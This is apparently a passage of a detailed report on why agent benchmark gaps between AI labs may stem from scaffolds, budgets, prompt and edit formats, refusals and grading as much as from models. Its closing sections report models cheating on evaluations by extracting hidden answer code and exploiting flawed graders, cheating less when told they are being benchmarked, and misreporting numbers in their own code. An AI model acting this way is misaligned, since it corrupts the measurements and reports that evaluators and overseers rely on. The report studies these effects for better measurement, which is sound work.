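| Claude Opus 4.5 | Corrected | 82% | 90% | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Corrected | 100% | 92% | -8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Corrected | 51% | 95% | +44 |

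Some of Opus 4.5's remaining 8 points may not come from the scaffold either, because the model had reasoning switched on in Claude Code and off in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 had the same difference in reasoning settings but did better in CORE-Agent. A difference of three tasks could also be luck.

GPT-5.4's 44-point difference is too large for that. At the same reasoning setting, it failed 19 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and two in Codex. It accounts for 19 of the 26 failures among the three models that Nadgir and colleagues ran in CORE-Agent. Of those 26 failures, 14 came from calculating or reporting the wrong quantity, and five from problems with reading images or using the web. GPT-5.4 also scored 85% in OpenCode at a higher reasoning setting, so it can do well outside OpenAI's own scaffold.

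The leaderboard team was unsure why Opus 4.5 improved so much in Claude Code. It suggested that Anthropic might have tuned the 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Later results fit neither explanation well, because Opus 4.6, which is newer and stronger than Opus 4.5, solved every task in CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent's instructions may still have confused GPT-5.4.

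The better scaffold also cost less, so its higher score did not come from more spending. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's official leaderboard, lists a total cost of $87 for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and $153 to $169 for the model's two runs that scored 42%.

### Conditions for a large or small effect

The clearest cause of a large effect is a limit that ends the run in one scaffold but not in another, as with Lewis's small context windows and OpenCode's cut-off responses. Raising the limit far enough shrinks the effect. A model's general strength is a poor predictor of whether it will hit such a limit, because a strong model can also fill a context window or run out of turns.

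A scaffold can also score poorly because it is badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19% with a minimal adapter, the code that links it to the benchmark, and 73% with a complete one. A tester who saw only the first score might have blamed the model.

Training can also make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. In another study that Liu and Han cite, models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in a different one, while versions without that training varied far less. Leading labs may train their models in their native scaffolds, but Opus 5.5's results suggest that this doesn't necessarily make a model dependent on one.

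Changing the scaffold had little effect when capable models ran in mature scaffolds under limits that let them finish. Further work on such a scaffold may change little. Liu and Han also describe a test of 35 successive releases of one scaffold with the model fixed, which found no significant gain even though token use nearly doubled. But most of this evidence comes from software repair and command-line work, where developers have refined their scaffolds extensively. On CORE-Bench, which is closer to research, one pairing of model and scaffold did much worse than the others.

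In eight of the twelve comparisons on Liu and Han's larger set of repairs, the difference between two scaffolds was at most 5 points with 90% confidence. If moving each lab's model from its native scaffold to a shared one changed its score by at most 5 points, the scaffolds could account for at most 10 of the 25 points between lab A's and lab B's agents. If lab B's scaffold suited its model as badly as CORE-Agent suited GPT-5.4, the scaffolds could account for all 25.

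## Does changing the scaffold change which lab leads?

If a scaffold adds 20 points to both labs' scores, the same lab still leads. The leader can change if the labs' agents run in different scaffolds, because the better scaffold can raise the weaker model's score above the stronger model's. It can also change when both models run in the same scaffold, if that scaffold suits one model better than the other. How often a shared scaffold changes the leader depends on how closely scores fit a simple additive rule, in which each score is the model's contribution plus the scaffold's.

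### When models and scaffolds simply add up

In the additive rule of Ge and colleagues, the chance of success is

P(success) = sigmoid(model ability + scaffold ability - task difficulty)

Take model A with an ability of 1.0 and model B with 0.4, a plain scaffold with an ability of 0 and a better one with 0.8, and a task with a difficulty of 0.5. The formula gives these success rates:

| | Plain scaffold (0) | Better scaffold (0.8) |
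|---|---|---|
| Model A (1.0) | 62% | 79% |
| Model B (0.4) | 48% | 67% |

Model A leads in both columns, and it would lead in any other shared scaffold, because the scaffold adds the same amount to both models. But if A runs in the plain scaffold and B in the better one, B wins by 67% to 62%. If A has the better scaffold and B the plain one, A leads by 31 points, more than twice its lead in either shared scaffold. On the log-odds scale,

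A's lead = 0.6 + (ability of A's scaffold - ability of B's scaffold)

so B comes out ahead whenever its scaffold is better by more than 0.6. No interaction is needed for that.

A's lead shrinks from about 15 points in the plain scaffold to 12 in the better one, but only because the curve flattens at higher success rates. The smaller gap therefore isn't evidence that the better scaffold suits B more than A.

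Ge and colleagues' estimates for real agents suggest that such reversals are easy to produce. The three strongest models in their data were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (with an ability of 3.66 logits), OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (3.44) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (3.33). Two scaffolds, Terminus KIRA and Terminus 2, differed by 1.22 logits. Near a 50% success rate, the gap between the best and third-best models corresponds to about 8 percentage points, and the gap between those two scaffolds to about 30. The scaffold gap is also larger than the 1.02 logits between lab A's and lab B's agents in the invented example.

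The scaffold estimates are rough, however, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds in the analysis appeared only once. For those 46, the scaffold's effect could hardly be separated from the effect of the one model it was used with.

### How well does the additive rule predict?

The rule predicts well for new pairings on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, but its predictions are much weaker for benchmarks left entirely out of the fit. The table shows how often each method assigned a higher chance of success to an actual success than to an actual failure. Random guessing would score 50%.

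| What the additive fit had not seen | Baseline | Additive fit | Fit that included the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings of model and scaffold, SWE-bench Verified | 85.2% | 93.0% | 94.9% |
| Pairings of model and scaffold, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 83.9% | 92.3% | 93.5% |
| The whole of SWE-bench Pro | 57.1% | 69.6% | 91.3% |
| The whole of GSO (making software faster) | 63.7% | 74.3% | 91.2% |

The weaker predictions aren't evidence against adding the two abilities. For a benchmark that nobody had run, Ge and colleagues had to estimate each task's difficulty from its description, tests and reference solution. When they included the results in the fit, they could estimate difficulty from those instead, and the same additive formula reached 91%. SWE-bench Pro and GSO also ran every model in a single scaffold, so their results couldn't reveal an interaction between model and scaffold.

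The strong predictions for new pairings are weak evidence that model and scaffold abilities add up, because accuracy depends mostly on knowing which tasks are hard. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum of the two abilities with either the larger or the smaller of the two, accuracy in a related test fell only from 93.9% to 93.7%. Yet these formulas have very different implications for agents. Under the larger-of-the-two rule, improving a scaffold doesn't help until its ability exceeds the model's.

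In another check, model abilities estimated only from runs in Terminus 2 had a correlation of 0.974 with abilities estimated from all the scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But the average model had run in only about three scaffolds, one of which was Terminus 2, so the two sets of estimates share much of their data. The models also ranged from very weak to very strong, and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

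### When the pairing matters

An interaction adds a term to the formula for each pairing of model and scaffold. Suppose model B's lab trained it inside the better scaffold of the example, and B gains an extra 0.9 there. B's success rate in that scaffold rises from 67% to 83%, which beats A's 79%, while A still leads by 62% to 48% in the plain one. Testers who chose the better scaffold would then name a different winner from testers who chose the plain one, even though both groups ran a fair comparison in a shared scaffold. The winner changes only if the interaction exceeds the 0.6 gap between the models.

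*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for interactions between scaffold and model in public results from SWE-bench Verified. It fits 20 average scores, covering ten scaffolds and seven models, as the sum of a scaffold effect and a model effect. The sum accounts for 98.9% of the variance. This is weak support for the additive rule, because a fit with 16 adjustable numbers for 20 scores could hardly have been poor.

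They then tested directly for interactions, meaning whether a scaffold's effect depends on the model. For two scaffolds and two models with results for all four pairings, they calculated how far one scaffold beat the other with each model, then subtracted one difference from the other. If scaffold effects were the same for every model, the result would be close to zero. Six of nine tests showed a statistically significant interaction after correction for multiple testing. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scaffold epam-ai-run solved 95 more of the 500 tasks than SWE-agent did, but with Claude 4 Sonnet it solved only 51 more. The order of epam-ai-run and another scaffold, Agentless, reversed when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o.

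The flattening of the curve could explain part of the drop from 95 tasks to 51, since Claude 4 Sonnet is the stronger model. A reversal would need another explanation, because stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change which score is higher.

The better scaffold differed between models in that case, but the same model could still lead in both scaffolds. Suppose one model scores 60% in scaffold X and 50% in scaffold Y, while another scores 30% in X and 40% in Y. The first model does better in X and the second does better in Y, but the first leads in both. Liu and colleagues' tests show that no single correction for a scaffold works for every model, but they don't show how often the leading model changes.

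The significance tests account for the choice of tasks but not for differences between repeated submissions, and most pairings had only one submission. Three submissions of epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, and both comparisons described above depend on that pairing. When Liu and colleagues used the best submission of each pairing instead of the average, five of the nine interactions remained significant. The teams also chose their models and built their scaffolds together, so an apparent interaction may arise because one team spent longer tuning its prompts for one model.

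Interactions between model and scaffold can also affect how well an agent copes with small changes to a task. *The Jagged Frontier* summarises a 2026 experiment in which Mahmud and colleagues rewrote code in software repair tasks without changing what it did, for example by renaming variables. On the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B's success rate fell by 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 in OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 1.8 and about 1.0, so Qwen coped better in mini-SWE-agent and Claude coped better in OpenCode. These figures come from rewritten versions of only 28 tasks.

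### How often do models change places?

*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares scaffolds using results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which typically runs a model in one general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark. About half of the scaffold changes affected all the models in broadly the same way, and the other half helped some models and hurt others. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis for scientific research, the specialised scaffold made every model more accurate and cheaper to run, roughly as the additive rule predicts. On GAIA, changing the scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

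Their rank correlations show the same variety:

| Benchmark | Order of models in two scaffolds |
|---|---|
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Largely the same |
| GAIA | Kendall's correlation of 0.17, so about 58% of pairs keep their order |
| CORE-Bench Hard, from CORE-Agent to Claude Code | Negative |

The article's main text reports substantial reordering on most benchmarks, but its appendix says that most pairs of scaffolds preserve the ranking moderately well. The appendix's description agrees better with the additive fits, though even then two close competitors could easily swap places.

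The GAIA figure of 0.17 is uncertain. Hardy and colleagues' counts for the same leaderboard imply that about 13 models ran in both GAIA scaffolds. If two rankings of 13 models were unrelated, Kendall's correlation would have a standard error of about 0.21, so 0.17 is compatible with both no agreement and moderate agreement.

Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do, after removing the effects of the benchmark and the cost of the run. Stronger models usually cost more, so removing the effect of cost probably also removes part of the difference between models. The result is therefore weak evidence that the scaffold matters more than the model on any given benchmark, and it doesn't show whether a scaffold changes the order of the models.

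Hardy and colleagues estimate the agreement between scaffolds in a way that allows for the choice of tasks and for missing results. They call it inter-scaffold reliability. With many tasks, it comes close to

variance between models / (variance between models + model-by-scaffold variance)

and it can be read as the correlation between the models' results in two scaffolds drawn at random. It ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, where agents use live websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. By the formula that turns a correlation into odds, two scaffolds would put about 55% of pairs of models in the same order on Online Mind2Web and 82% on CORE-Bench Hard. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the margins are wide. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

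CORE-Bench Hard therefore has the best agreement between scaffolds in one analysis and a negative correlation in the other, mostly because the analyses compare different models. Hardy and colleagues used 34 model configurations, from weak to strong, in three scaffolds. The negative correlation involves Claude Code, which the leaderboard ran with Claude models. Among the four Claude models with original scores in both scaffolds (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5), two pairs keep their order and four reverse, which gives a Kendall correlation of -0.33. Three of the four reversals involve Opus 4.1. A few similar models from one lab can easily change places on a benchmark that ranks a broad range of models consistently, and such changes are little evidence of whether Anthropic leads OpenAI.

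The variances from Hardy and colleagues' joint analysis give a rough estimate of how often two models would keep their order on agent benchmarks in general if the scaffold changed. The model and model-by-benchmark effects, which carry over between scaffolds, have a combined variance of 0.88, compared with 0.43 for interactions that involve the scaffold. With unlimited tasks, results in two scaffolds would correlate at 0.88 / 1.31, or 0.67, and about 73% of pairs of models would keep their order.

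Suppose lab A led by 1.02 logits when both labs used the same scaffold, and luck played no part. If the abilities and interactions are normally distributed, A would also lead in another randomly chosen shared scaffold about 72% of the time. Running more tasks in the original scaffold wouldn't improve those odds. On Online Mind2Web, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a ranking of models only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the small number of scaffolds tried.

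Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of rankings between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairings of a model and a scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves. A leaderboard can therefore rank two agents correctly and still be a poor guide to which lab has the better model.

### Stable rankings of agents

Ndzomga found that running only some of a benchmark's tasks gives a ranking close to the full benchmark's, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 that held up across changes of scaffold. These correlations don't measure whether the ranking itself stays the same when the scaffold changes, so they don't contradict the reordering above.

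In the most relevant test, Ndzomga set aside every agent that used one scaffold, then used the remaining agents' results to choose which tasks to keep, for example those that 30% to 70% of these agents had solved. Ndzomga ranked the held-out agents by their scores on the chosen tasks and compared this with their ranking on the full benchmark. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 with the best selection method for each benchmark.

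Each agent keeps the same scaffold when its rank on the chosen tasks is compared with its rank on the full set, so any advantage from a good scaffold appears in both rankings. On CORE-Bench Hard, 15 of the 45 tasks reproduced the ranking of agents in an unfamiliar scaffold with a correlation of 0.91, but models can still change rank when they move from CORE-Agent to Claude Code. The correlations are also higher because the chosen tasks count towards the full score they are supposed to predict.

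The chosen tasks predicted the sizes of the gaps less reliably than the order. They predicted 90% of the variance in full scores when a single agent was left out, but only 65% when a whole scaffold was. A shortened benchmark is therefore a reasonable way to find out which of two agents leads, but a less reliable way to measure the gap between them, especially when one uses a new scaffold.

### Research tasks on which the lead changed hands

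An early reversal between two labs appeared on *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch. A language model grades each attempt against a list of requirements, 8,316 across all the papers. OpenAI's researchers, who built the benchmark, ran each agent three times on every paper, for up to 12 hours per run.

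The main scaffold, BasicAgent, let the model decide when it had finished. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% with it and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. The researchers found in the logs that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, after either reporting the work as complete or meeting a problem it couldn't solve. They built another scaffold, IterativeAgent, which removed the option to stop early and told the model to work in small steps. With IterativeAgent, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%.

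Anthropic's lead of 7.8 points became a deficit of 8.3. Luck in the runs is unlikely to explain this reversal, since each gap is at least about nine times its standard error. However, 20 papers are too few to estimate precisely how large either gap would be on other papers. The additive rule can't explain the reversal either, because both models ran in the same scaffold each time, and changing it helped one model and hurt the other.

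Removing the option to stop explains why o1 improved, but not why Claude got worse. *PaperBench* suggests that the new prompts suited OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, and that Claude might have beaten o1's 24.4% in a version of BasicAgent that only prevented early stopping, which the researchers did not run. Gundlach and colleagues recommend measuring a model's maximum ability by its best score across several scaffolds. By that rule o1 wins by 3.4 points, but only because the researchers wrote a second scaffold that happened to suit it. Trying another scaffold for Claude could have changed the result.

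A few later comparisons also have different leaders in different scaffolds. The table gives the lead in percentage points, except in the last row.

| Test | Models | One scaffold | Another scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | BasicAgent: Anthropic by 7.8 | IterativeAgent: OpenAI by 8.3 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, corrected | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | CORE-Agent: Anthropic by 49 | Native scaffolds: OpenAI by 3 |
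| GAIA, Level 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 | ReAct: OpenAI by 7 | Planner-then-executor: Google by 4 |
| τ-bench retail (customer service) | Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o | Act: OpenAI by one task of 15 | ReAct: Anthropic by one task of 15 |

PaperBench is the only row in which each lab has a clear lead under a different scaffold. On CORE-Bench Hard, changing the scaffold erased Anthropic's huge lead, but OpenAI's resulting 3-point lead is unconvincing because it is a difference of one task out of 39. The small leads in the GAIA row (from Starace) and the τ-bench row (from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*) could easily be luck.

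These pairs also include only cases in which the leader changed. Many other pairs keep their order. In the GAIA experiment, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by at least 35 points in all three scaffolds, and on τ-bench Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 in all four. A lead is most likely to hold in a new scaffold when the models are far apart in general ability. The size of a gap alone is not enough to infer such a difference. In the CORE-Bench row, for example, the 49-point gap would have misleadingly suggested that the two models were far apart.

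### Training a model inside its own scaffold

Labs may produce interactions between models and scaffolds on purpose. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code with reinforcement learning while adapting Claude Code to Claude's strengths, which it can study more closely than any outsider. OpenAI could do the same with GPT and Codex. The model and scaffold might then improve together in ways other companies can't easily copy, and the model might do worse in scaffolds it wasn't trained in. Ge and colleagues warn about the additive rule because of this possibility.

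Gundlach and colleagues present this as speculation, prompted by how well Claude models did in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard. The evidence that models generally do better in their own lab's scaffold is mixed. GPT-5.4 did far better in Codex than in CORE-Agent, but Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. METR found no significant advantage for either Codex or Claude Code.

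Terminal-Bench 2.0 is further evidence against a native advantage. Claude Opus 4.5 did better there in Factory Droid, Letta Code, Terminus 2 and Goose than in Claude Code. This helps explain why Ge and colleagues' fit ranks Claude Code 65th out of 72 scaffolds, with an ability of -0.71. Their formula has no term for a special match between model and scaffold, so a large gain for Claude models in Claude Code would have raised Claude Code's estimated ability. The low estimate therefore counts against a large native advantage on that benchmark, at least for the Claude models of the time.

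A high score in a native scaffold wouldn't prove that joint training was the cause, since Claude Code might help any model. Testing this would require running other labs' models in it too. If Claude Code raised GPT's and Kimi's scores as much as Claude's, the benefit would come from the scaffold, and adding the model's and scaffold's abilities would describe the scores well. If it raised only Claude's, there would be an interaction between model and scaffold. Even then, the cause might be prompts that Anthropic wrote with Claude in mind rather than anything Claude learned in training. To isolate the effect of training, a lab would need to compare two copies of a model trained on the same tasks in different scaffolds.

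If joint training becomes important, running both labs' models in a shared scaffold will no longer be a neutral comparison. A scaffold that neither lab trained on could lower one model's score by 2 points and the other's by 20, depending on how narrowly each lab had trained its model for its own scaffold. The result would still be useful to a company that plans to run both models in that shared scaffold. A customer who uses Claude Code or Codex as supplied would learn more from comparing each model in its own lab's scaffold, even though that comparison can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

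## What else in the test setup can create a gap?

Two agents in equally good scaffolds can still get very different scores for reasons unrelated to their models' abilities. The testers may have used different settings for each, such as giving one agent more memory, or a shared setting may have affected one model more than the other.

### Exposure before the run

A model may have trained on the tasks or very similar ones. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 points out that the leading models' time horizons in 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in METR's data. The topic of each task was public, so a lab could train its model on similar work, even by accident. Learning to solve two more of the 14 would raise a model's success rate in that range by 14 percentage points. The test was therefore vulnerable, though this doesn't show that any lab exploited it. METR's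 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now uses a larger set of tasks.

Wang and Heckel's practice experiment showed that familiarity can matter a great deal. Agents with web access can also find answers during the run. Epoch AI warns that they may come across the original dataset or sites that repost its problems, so testers have to keep updating a list of blocked sites.

A lead that shrinks on private or newly written tasks of the same kind and difficulty is a sign of exposure to the public tasks. If lab A's agent led by 25 points on public tasks and 10 on new ones, exposure could explain up to 15 points of its lead. Luck could also explain the difference if there were only a few new tasks.

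### Prompt wording and edit formats

A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) ranked models using a default prompt, then again after automatically tuning the prompt for each model. Tuning changed which model ranked first on both GSM8K and MMLU. On average, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation below 0.5, so fewer than 75% of model pairs kept their order. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tried five prompting methods on four leading models and two open ones, and the models' order changed on five of seven benchmarks.

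The wording of simple questions may matter less for reasoning models. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so chance could explain that range.

Coding agents also have to send each file change in a format that the scaffold can apply. In one common format, an edit fails unless the model quotes the old text exactly. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026) changed only the edit tool, giving each line a short code computed from its content so that the model can name a line without quoting it. According to Septryana (2026), Grok Code Fast 1's score rose from 6.7% to 68.3%, while Grok 4 Fast's accuracy stayed the same and it used 61% fewer tokens. Comparing these two models in the old format would have greatly exaggerated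 the difference in their coding ability.

The format of the input matters too. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gave models review comments on long R scripts and asked them to make the changes. A format that added the relevant line of code and its line number, without changing the comments' wording, raised the scores of three of five locally run models by 8.5 to 52.8 points. The same format cut output on a typical task by 27% for Claude Opus and 71% for Claude Sonnet.

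Poor format fit is fairly easy to recognise, because the failures are mechanical and often concentrated in one model. In the R experiment, gemma3 produced 91% of the failures in which a model returned the whole script instead of the requested edits. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes a coding benchmark that reports how often each model follows the edit format, separately from how often it solves the exercise. The two figures fit together as

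success rate = share of tasks with usable edits × success rate on those tasks

Suppose lab B's agent, which solved 14 of the 40 invented tasks, failed to produce a usable edit on 16 of them. It solved 14 of the other 24, or 58%, which is close to lab A's 60%. The bad edits may have been on the harder tasks, so 58% is probably too high, but a result like this is a good reason to rerun the agent with another edit format.

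### The connection to the model

Testers usually reach a model through an online service, and the same model can perform differently on different services. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers. It retried failed requests up to three times and counted any that still failed as wrong answers. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty or cut-off replies, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. The reasoning-effort setting that Epoch sent through an intermediary did not reach Amazon Bedrock, so gpt-oss did equally well at its low, medium and high settings.

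Providers made more mistakes with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the established Qwen3 models. A comparison soon after a release can therefore underestimate the newer model. Leading labs avoid many of these problems by hosting their own closed models, but the choice of interface still affects scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface, and the Chinese lab MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on a customer service benchmark.

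The largest measured case is a leading model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to work out. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two ways. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which treats all models alike, and 99.9% with an adapter from OpenAI that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

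Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the standard software, so Astra led by 32.5 points under equal conditions. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Claude's 30.2% would more than double the lead, to almost 70 points. OpenAI's adapter was not available for Claude, so the results don't show how much Claude would gain from keeping its own reasoning.

Signs of a faulty connection include empty replies, cut-off replies and error codes in the logs, as well as identical scores at every effort setting. For example, an unrecognised error code ended some of Starace's Claude runs. A tester can also check for a faulty connection by rerunning a few tasks through the lab's own service and comparing the results.

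### Tokens, time and effort

A token limit that one model rarely reaches can cut off many of another model's answers. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, planned to allow 2,048 tokens per answer when models ran in a scaffold, but a configuration error limited them to 1,024. On questions that test whether models refuse harmless requests, 42% of Gemini 3 Pro's logged responses reached at least 1,000 tokens, compared with 2% of GPT-5.2's. Gemini was therefore more exposed to the limit, but some of the long responses may have been complete, so these figures don't measure how much the limit lowered scores. On multiple-choice questions, the scoring program could not read 3.0% of Gemini's answers from the service where the limit applied, compared with 0.6% from Google's own services.

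Reasoning effort is also part of the budget. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one benchmark when working as a single model, 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 at 88.0. In "ultra mode" it scored 91.9, a lead of 3.9 points. Zvi explains in *GPT-5.6* that this mode lets the model start sub-agents, so it changes how the work is organised as well as how much computing the model uses.

The leader stayed the same in that case, but changing the budget can also reverse the order if one agent works fast and the other keeps improving for longer. Suppose agent A solves 45% of tasks within an hour and 50% within eight, while agent B solves 30% within an hour and 60% within eight. A would lead by 15 points with a one-hour limit and B would lead by 10 with an eight-hour limit, so a test at only one of these limits would miss the reversal.

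A tester should check what share of each agent's runs ended because they hit a limit. After each evaluation, METR checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. If only one agent often hit the limit, rerunning both with a higher limit will show how much of the gap the limit caused.

### Memory and processors

Agents can also run out of computer memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each task the recommended resources and shut down its container (the agent's isolated environment) as soon as it used more. The loosest had no cap.

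| Resource cap | Runs that hit infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap then cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4, so at least 2 of those points must have come from approaches that worked only with more resources.

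A memory cap can favour one model even when it is the same for all. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical network, some models start by installing a large set of standard data science packages, which uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools and finish within the limit. Both approaches can work if the cap is generous.

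Six points is far less than the 25-point gap between lab A's and lab B's agents. The effect was smaller still on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.5 points. Research-style tasks that process large datasets or train models could be more sensitive to resources, but Anthropic did not test any. Anthropic suggests treating leads under 3 points with scepticism unless the testers have documented and matched the resources. The logs should show when a container shut down for exceeding its limit, and a rerun with a higher limit will show whether the shutdown affected the score.

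### Refusals

Safety filters can block a task that the model could have done. Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6's safeguards differ between models and include checks while the model is writing, signals from the user's account, and different levels of access. Two testers may therefore see different refusal rates from the same model. METR (2026) tested both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version described as "railfree", which outside testers would not normally have.

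How much refusals affect the score depends on how testers count them. Suppose lab B's agent refused 8 of the 40 invented tasks and solved 14. It would score 35% (14 of 40) if refusals count as failures, or 44% (14 of 32) if they are excluded. If testers exclude them, they also need to score lab A's agent on the same 32 tasks, since the refused ones may have been unusually easy or hard. If A's agent solved 18 of the 32, it would score 56%, and half of its 25-point lead on all 40 tasks would have come from the tasks that B's agent refused.

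Testers can miss a refusal because an agent may refuse one step of a task and complete the rest. Gringras used a language model to judge responses, then rescored them with a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. Relying on the program's scores would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Reading a sample of each model's failures is a safer check, especially if the failures cluster in biology or computer security.

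### Answer format and grading

The answer format can also change which model leads. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Some of the questions tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. The table shows the five models' average score on four sets of questions, and two leading models' scores on sycophancy. Higher scores are better, including on sycophancy.

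| Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge), five models | 85% | 76% |
| BBQ (social bias), five models | 94% | 99% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), five models | 79% | 85% |
| Sycophancy, five models | 34% | 53% |
| Sycophancy, GPT-5.2 | 57% | 60% |
| Sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 75% |

On the 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 15 points in multiple choice and trailed it by 15 in open answers. With so few questions, each lead has a standard error of about 8 points and could be luck. The 30-point swing between the two formats has a standard error of about 11, which makes it more convincing than either lead.

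The two forms also used different graders. A program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open ones. The swing therefore can't be attributed to the format alone. A multiple-choice question also shows the model the sycophantic answer, which may increase sycophancy more in some models than in others.

A scaffold can change the question format without the tester noticing. One of Gringras's scaffolds split each question into parts and passed them to separate copies of the model, usually without the answer options. Restoring the options recovered 91% of the points that Opus 4.6 had lost in that scaffold, but only 40% of those GPT-5.2 had lost. Part of the apparent difference in how well the scaffold suited each model therefore came from how each performed without the options.

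Graders for research-style tasks also make mistakes, although these tasks are seldom multiple-choice. CORE-Bench's grader, for example, rejected correct answers over rounding. A tester can find such errors by grading the same outputs with a second method and reading the ones on which the two methods disagree. The second method has to cover both agents, because correcting only one agent's failures would create a new bias.

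### Runs that cheat

After the automatic grading, testers still have to decide how to count runs that cheated. An agent that can run code may find the hidden tests, copy a stored answer or alter the scoring program. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

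| Runs that cheated count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of the three rules measures ability well. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust.

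The rule for scoring cheating can also change which lab leads. gentic.news, citing an observer's account of METR's results, reports that GPT-5.4 has a time horizon of 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 hours if it counts as success, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's model is far behind under the first rule and slightly ahead under the second, although the second comparison isn't quite fair unless any cheating by Claude also counts as success.

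How much an agent cheats depends on the prompt as well as the model. In a small experiment by BlueDot, OpenAI's o3 cheated in all ten runs of a task about speeding up a training run. Explicitly forbidding it to copy a reference model made no difference, but adding one line that threatened disqualification cut the cheating to three runs in ten. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, told two Claude models that their environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If cheating counts as failure, one line in the prompt could change the gap between two models without changing either model's ability.

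*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. peralice's results give reason for caution about such findings. Fable 5.2 seemed almost entirely honest in most of the test environments but still exploited a flawed grader on a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task. It also sometimes misreported the numbers used in its own code, which at first made correct detections of cheating look like grader errors.

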